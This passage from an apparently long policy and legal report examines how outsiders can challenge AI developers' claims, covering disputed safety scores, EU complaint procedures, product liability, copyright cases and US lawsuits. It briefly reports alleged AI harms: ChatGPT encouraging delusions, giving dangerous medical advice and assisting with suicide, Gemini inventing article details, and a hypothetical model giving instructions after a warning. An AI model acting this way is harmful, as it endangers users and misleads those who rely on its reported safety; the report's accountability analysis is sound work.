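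Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. The team sent a letter about each one and followed the results for a year.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | – |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | 150 days |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | – |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | None, online |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | None, online |

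The journals published 23 letters, or 40%. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit a letter but took up to 257 days to print one. Publication rarely led to a formal correction, and the journals issued only two for the 58 trials. The *BMJ* corrected the outcomes of one trial, and *Annals* corrected a statement that a trial's plan was available on request, after the company involved said the plan was confidential.

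The editors' answers show how an organisation can turn away a documented challenge without resolving it:

- The *New England Journal* said it lacked space to report every planned outcome. Yet across the five journals, the articles added an average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes without declaring them. It also suggested that readers could compare the documents themselves.
- *JAMA* objected that the letters were repetitive and lacked detail. The team rewrote its later letters to meet these objections, but *JAMA* published none of them.
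- *Annals* posted a warning to readers about the project's assessments under four of the five letters. None of the trials' authors then responded to the concerns about their outcomes.

The *New England Journal* also gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in the team's assessment of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues concluded that the journal was wrong about all six. In one case, its editors had apparently confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The team knew of only two mistakes of its own among 756 discrepancies. Anyone could check this because the team had published its assessment of every outcome.

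The study covered only five prestigious journals, which may have treated a coordinated campaign differently from a single letter, and the team was a party to the disputes it described. Many of the discrepancies may not have changed a trial's conclusion. But other research also suggests that published criticism seldom changes authors' minds. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* examined 2,066 articles from journals that accept criticism and found that only 39 had received any. Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they maintained that their original conclusions were unchanged.

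AI developers may well be less receptive than medical journals, because a correction could affect sales or a decision to release a model. Developers are also defending their own tests, whereas a journal's editors are defending a trial that someone else ran. But it is much easier to prove a developer wrong if the model and the test are still available, because an outsider can rerun the test in hours, while few people can repeat a clinical trial.

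### What could carry over from the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to handle challenges to their decisions. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why. The user can complain to the platform and then go to an independent body. Researchers have a separate right to request data from the largest platforms.

| Procedure | Main rules | Possible version for model reports |
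|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Free for at least six months after the decision; a reasoned answer, under the supervision of qualified staff | The developer must explain why it is keeping or correcting a disputed claim |
| Out-of-court dispute body (Article 21) | Free or nearly free for users; normally decides within 90 days; can't bind either side | Independent evaluators examine the test and publish an opinion |
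| Researcher data access (Article 40) | Approved researchers can study systemic risks in the EU; the platform can ask to change a request that threatens trade secrets or security | Approved researchers can see test questions, model outputs and the exact version tested |

The duty to give reasons would be the easiest part to adopt, since a developer that has checked a claim already knows why it accepts or rejects the challenge. An outside body would be harder to set up. Content disputes usually concern one post or account, and the person complaining has an obvious stake, whereas a dispute over a model's safety score could affect millions of people and may take an expert several days and expensive computing time to settle. Many qualified evaluators also work with the developers they would have to judge. Limiting the procedure to claims that support a release decision would keep the number of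 cases manageable.

Even without binding force, a published opinion that a safety score was wrong would give customers a reason to ask questions, and the AI Office could use it as a starting point. But a developer could still ignore it, so the procedure would work best with companies that care about their reputation.

Researcher access may be the most useful of the three procedures, because it would give outsiders the evidence they need for a good complaint. The Digital Services Act lets a platform object to a request but requires it to suggest another way to provide suitable data. For a dangerous-capability test, a developer could let researchers inspect the questions on its own computers instead of sending them a copy.

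The reasons platforms have given suggest that a duty to answer doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons, each from a different platform, in the EU's public database. In 18 of them, the free text didn't explain why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty". The database also has no field for how to challenge a decision, although the notice sent to the user must explain this. A language model graded the small sample and Brandes checked the results, so the exact counts are uncertain, but officials evidently need to read the answers they require.

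### One disputed safety score

Suppose a developer reports in its system card that its model refused 490 of 500 dangerous requests, or 98%. A university team in Kraków runs the same test and counts 455 refusals, or 91%. If the true refusal rate was the same in both runs, chance would produce a gap of more than about three percentage points less than 5% of the time, so the seven-point gap needs another explanation.

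The team needs to learn from the system card which model version and test settings were used, whether a separate filter was on, and what counted as a refusal. If the requests are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to the team under a confidentiality agreement. The developer should also keep the tested version available.

The team sends the developer all 500 answers, not only the 45 that it counted as failures. This makes it harder to dismiss the challenge as a selection of bad examples. The developer should then answer four questions:

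- Does it get the same result when it repeats the team's test?
- What explains the difference between the scores?
- Does the published figure stand, and if not, what should replace it?
- Did the decision to release the model depend on this figure, and is that decision still justified?

Suppose the developer explains that it counts an answer as a refusal if the answer begins with a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. The team finds that 30 of its 45 failures are of this kind. By the developer's rule, the model refused 485 requests in the team's test, or 97%, and the remaining one-point gap could easily be due to chance. The developer did its arithmetic correctly, but most readers would have misunderstood the word "refused". It should publish its rule and recount its own 500 answers, ignoring the warnings.

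Coordinated Flaw Disclosure proposes sending the dispute to an independent panel if the developer refuses to answer, but the EU has no such panel for model reports. The team can write to the AI Office or the scientific panel, though neither has to reply. A downstream provider could file a formal complaint only if it can connect the misleading score to a breach of the Act. That may be difficult if the score appears only in a voluntary system card.

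The dispute would matter more if the developer had signed the Code's safety chapter and used the same score in its Model Report. The developer would then have to update the report if the team's evidence undermined the case for release. An official reading random samples from the original test might also quickly notice responses that give warnings and then instructions.

The team can also publish its findings. Security researchers often wait 90 days before publishing, as a Google team did after finding a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. If the Kraków team wrote to the developer on 1 March 2027, it would have to wait until 30 May, while customers continued to rely on the 98% figure. The team could instead give the developer a short time to reply, then publish its score and marking rule, and hold back the prompts that produced dangerous instructions until the developer had fixed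 the problem.

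## Taking a developer's claim to court

The Kraków team can show that a refusal rate misleads readers, but it can't force the developer to produce its test records or correct the figure. A court may be able to order both. The AI Act doesn't create a right to sue for this purpose, though Article 85, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, leaves "other administrative or judicial remedies" open. Anyone who wants to sue over a report has to find another law that fits the complaint, and each of these laws protects different people.

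| Route | Who can sue | What they must show | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Approved consumer organisations and public bodies | A breach of a listed EU law that harms or could harm consumers | An end to the breach, or compensation |
| Misleading commercial practice | Consumers, consumer organisations, national authorities and, in some countries, competitors | A claim likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a decision | An end to the claim, compensation or a fine |
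| Product liability | Injured people, and insurers that have paid them | A defect, damage and a link between them | Compensation |
| Copyright | Rightsholders and the societies that represent them | Unlawful use of a protected work | An end to the use, information and damages |
| Access to documents | People and organisations in the EU, and EU citizens elsewhere | That the Commission wrongly withheld a document | Cancellation of the refusal |

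National courts hear the first four kinds of case and can ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. Disputes over the Commission's documents go to the EU's General Court.

### Collective actions

Directive (EU) 2020/1828 lets approved organisations sue a company on behalf of many consumers, but only for breaches of the laws listed in the directive's annex. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to that list. Since 2 August 2026, these organisations have been able to sue over breaches of the Act. An organisation that only wants the company to stop the breach doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless.

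In its training content summary, OpenAI first denies training on users' conversations and then allows for the possibility. An association could argue that these answers breach Article 53(1)(d) and ask a court to order a correction, using the published summary as its main evidence. Blankvoort and colleagues regard low-quality summaries as potential breaches of that article, and their list of checks would help the association specify what is wrong. Compensation would be much harder to win because it is unclear what users lose when a summary is confusing.

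OpenAI's best defence might be Article 88, which gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V". OpenAI could argue that a national court therefore can't order a provider to obey rules that only the Commission enforces. The association could reply that Article 88 divides work between the Commission and national authorities, and that the EU put the whole Act on the list without excluding Chapter V. The association seems to have the better argument, but no court appears to have decided the question.

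A case under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, offers the association some support. The Commission is the sole enforcer of that law too. In May 2025, a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused the urgent request, but it first considered whether Meta had broken the Digital Markets Act. However, that law sets out how national courts and the Commission cooperate, and the AI Act has no similar procedure for Chapter V.

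A collective action might also give the association access to documents that the public can't see. If the association presents the evidence it can reasonably obtain and identifies further evidence the company holds, the court can order the company to disclose it. The AI Act's confidentiality rules bind the authorities that receive the technical file, but they don't clearly prevent a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy, with protection for trade secrets.

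These actions protect consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, so they would not help the software firm in Tampere or a novelist who writes for a living. As of early December 2026, no collective action over model providers' duties appears to be public.

### Misleading claims about safety

Directive 2005/29/EC bans unfair commercial practices towards consumers. A factually correct claim can still be misleading under the directive, which expressly covers a product's risks and the results of tests on it. An example is the disputed refusal rate of 98%, which was accurate only under the developer's own marking rule.

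The claim must also be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A figure in a system card written for researchers might not qualify, but the same figure on a subscription page almost certainly would. The claimant must then show that the figure was likely to affect a consumer's decision. Few people choose a chatbot based on how often it refuses to help with weapons, so this law is probably better suited to claims about accuracy or children's safety.

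Article 12 of the directive could help outsiders most. A court can require the company to prove a factual claim where appropriate, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. In the Kraków dispute, the developer would have to produce its answers and marking rule, so the researchers wouldn't have to reconstruct them.

The directive could also give some of the Code of Practice's promises legal force. If a company tells consumers that it follows a code of conduct, breaking a firm and verifiable commitment in that code can be misleading, provided the breach is likely to affect consumers' decisions. A promise to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" is probably too flexible to qualify. The directive bans outright any false claim to have signed a code.

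A consumer who was misled can seek compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract, depending on national law. The directive can also be enforced through collective actions. A business customer such as the Tampere firm would have to rely on its contract or on separate rules against misleading advertising to businesses.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

If a model injures someone, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, may offer a stronger claim. It covers software, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market from that date. Under the original text, neither the old directive nor the new one covered products launched on 9 December itself, but the EU closed this gap in May 2026.

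The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. An AI agent that deletes someone's family photographs could therefore be a defective product. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a policyholder who loses money because an insurer's assistant misread a Finnish negative has no claim under it.

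Suppose a patient in Brno needs hospital treatment in March 2027 after an app recommends ten times the correct dose of a medicine. The app came out that January and runs on a model that another company released the same month. The patient can sue both companies, because the directive treats the model as a component of the app, even if the app reaches it over the internet.

The patient first needs enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as screenshots and hospital records. The court must then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence they hold, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. For the model's provider, this could include:

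- tests of how well the model calculates doses
- the documentation it gave the app's maker
- reports of similar mistakes by the model

The court can protect trade secrets and require the companies to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. The companies can also ask the court for evidence from the patient, such as the full conversation with the app.

If a company withholds relevant evidence that it has to disclose, the court presumes that its product was defective. The company can try to rebut this, but it would struggle without the evidence it withheld. Even if the company withholds nothing, the court could presume a defect if it considers a tenfold error an obvious malfunction. Once the patient has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

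The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of Article 55's duty to reduce systemic risks might count if, for example, a model attacked a hospital's computers and a patient died. A missing energy figure would not count, and neither would a breach of the voluntary Code alone.

The provider's statements can help either side. The court considers how the provider presented the product when deciding how much safety people could expect, so a confident claim in a brochure may raise the standard. A warning against using the model for doses may help the provider argue that the app's design caused the defect. But the provider can't escape liability to the patient through its terms of use.

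This gives companies a reason to write cautious documentation. It could also discourage testing, since a company can't disclose the results of a test it never ran. Two other rules reduce the advantage of not testing. Most providers must record evaluation results in their technical file. And a company that argues the defect was undiscoverable must show that scientific knowledge at the time made it impossible to discover, not just that the company itself didn't know about it. A flaw report that a researcher had already published would badly damage that defence.

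The patient normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and must sue within ten years of the product's launch. The Code's signatories must keep their model documentation for ten years, so it should usually still exist. For injuries that take longer to appear, the ten-year limit becomes 25 years, and a company may have deleted the documentation by then.

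People can still bring claims under national law based on a company's fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Copyright cases about training data

Three European cases raise the question of what a developer trained its model on. In each, the claimant had to rely on something other than a training content summary.

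| Case | Evidence of training on the works | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Like Company v Google* | None, according to an adviser to the Court of Justice | Awaiting the Court's judgment |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics | OpenAI's appeal is pending in Munich |
| *GEMA v Suno* | Suno didn't dispute it | GEMA largely won, but the judgment isn't final |

In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher alleges that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers in 2023 and 2024. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, and the judges held a hearing in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, recommended that it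 reject the two questions about training as hypothetical.

One heading in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) begins "Nothing supports the assumption" that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. The publisher's main example was poor evidence of training because Gemini had invented details. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Asked to summarise it, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that held 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article mentioned no pool, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

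A training content summary would probably not have saved this part of the case. The alleged infringements ended in May 2024, more than a year before the duty to publish summaries began. Even a recent summary that listed all the required domains could easily have left out a small regional website. Better evidence also wouldn't have overcome Szpunar's second reason for rejecting the questions, which was that training isn't an "online use" of press articles, the only kind of use that the publisher's right covers.

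According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. But the chatbot's answers may infringe a publisher's right if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or copied an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) emphasises the risk to Google, but the opinion's part on training was good news for developers. The judges don't have to follow the opinion.

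**GEMA v OpenAI.** The German music society GEMA had stronger evidence in its case about the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA argued that ChatGPT could reproduce substantial parts of the lyrics when prompted, which indicated that OpenAI had trained on them (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI*). GEMA won in a Munich court in November 2025, and OpenAI appealed the following month, according to the law firm MME (2026).

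The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Munich court considered the text and data mining exception so clearly inapplicable that it didn't need to consult the Court of Justice. But Szpunar devoted a long section of his opinion to whether the exception covers copying for training, so the law may be less clear than the Munich judges thought. The questions before the two courts weren't identical, though, because the Munich case also concerned lyrics stored in the finished model.

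**GEMA v Suno.** The same Munich court ruled against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music, on 31 July 2026. Suno had trained two versions of its model on six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the company didn't dispute the training, and that the recordings came from YouTube by a method that bypassed its copy protection.

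That method helps reconcile the ruling with Szpunar's opinion, because the exception covers only works a developer can lawfully access. But the court judged the training itself under American law, since it took place in the United States. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges spent 30 pages on "fair use", the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls this the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can create liability for copyright infringement in Germany.

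Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that GEMA won an order to stop the use, a right to information and confirmation that Suno owes damages. The right to information could give a rightsholder details that no summary has to contain, but only after the rightsholder wins in court. Koda, a Danish society, has also sued Suno, according to Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit*.

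None of these cases appears to have involved a training content summary, partly because of timing. GEMA sued Suno on 21 January 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), more than six months before the first summaries were due. Suno may not have to publish one even now, because the Commission's rough test for general-purpose models covers text, speech, images and video but doesn't mention music.

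In later cases, if a developer's summary names a dataset that contains a particular book, its author could present the summary in court as the developer's own statement. The developer gains little legal protection in return, since complying with the AI Act was no defence for Suno, according to Reed Smith. Developers therefore have a good reason to write "educational websites" instead of naming the sites.

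### Requests for the Commission's documents

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, residents and organisations registered in the EU a right to ask for documents the Commission holds. Applicants don't have to explain why they want them. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and can extend this once in exceptional cases. If the Commission refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the General Court.

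The right covers only existing documents. A researcher could request a signatory's Model Report, because the AI Office should have a copy. The researcher couldn't use the regulation to get a technical file that the Office had never asked for, or to make officials write an explanation.

Several exceptions apply to what the Commission does have.

| Exception | Example | Can a public interest in disclosure outweigh it? |
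|---|---|---|
| Public security | Test results that could help someone make a weapon | No |
| Commercial interests | The methods a company used to train its model | Yes |
| Inspections and investigations | Answers to the August 2026 requests for information | Yes |
| Unfinished decisions | A draft finding against a provider | Yes |

For some kinds of file, such as those on mergers, the EU's courts let the Commission presume that everything is confidential. The Commission presumed the same of X's risk report, and the Ombudsman objected. If a court accepted such a presumption for Model Reports, applicants would have to explain why a document they had never read shouldn't be confidential.

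Without a presumption, the Commission has to consider releasing part of a document, so a narrow request has a better chance. A journalist could ask for only the page that shows when OpenAI filed its incident report on the German wiki, rather than the whole report. The date is not a trade secret, and it would help to show whether the report was late. The Commission could still refuse if disclosure would harm an open investigation.

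Energy figures may be easier to obtain than most other technical facts. Under a separate regulation, the Commission must interpret several of the exceptions to disclosure narrowly when a document contains environmental information. The regulation defines this to include energy that affects the environment, so it probably covers the electricity used to train a model. But the AI Office would first have to request the technical file that contains the figure.

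Even a successful lawsuit may not produce the document quickly. The General Court can cancel a refusal, but the Commission then makes a new decision and may find another lawful reason to refuse.

### Contested safety claims in the United States

In the United States, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, Tech Policy Press reports. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes assisted with suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. California's attorney general filed a separate suit in November.

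The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is still gathering evidence. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands do not establish that either company deceived anyone.

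The legal question is what the company led consumers to believe and whether it was true, much as it is under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents before it decides whether to sue, while a European consumer association has to start with the evidence it can find. The AI Office can also demand documents, but only to check compliance with the AI Act.

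A claim that a model is "safe" is also much harder to test in court than a claim about its refusal rate. If OpenAI's own tests had shown that ChatGPT often reinforced users' delusions, the results would be strong evidence against a general promise of safety. If the company had published those results in a system card, it could argue that it hid nothing, although few parents read system cards before their children use a chatbot.

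OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". To check whether they lead the industry, a court would need results from the same test on several companies' chatbots, run with accounts set to the same user age and scored by the same rule.
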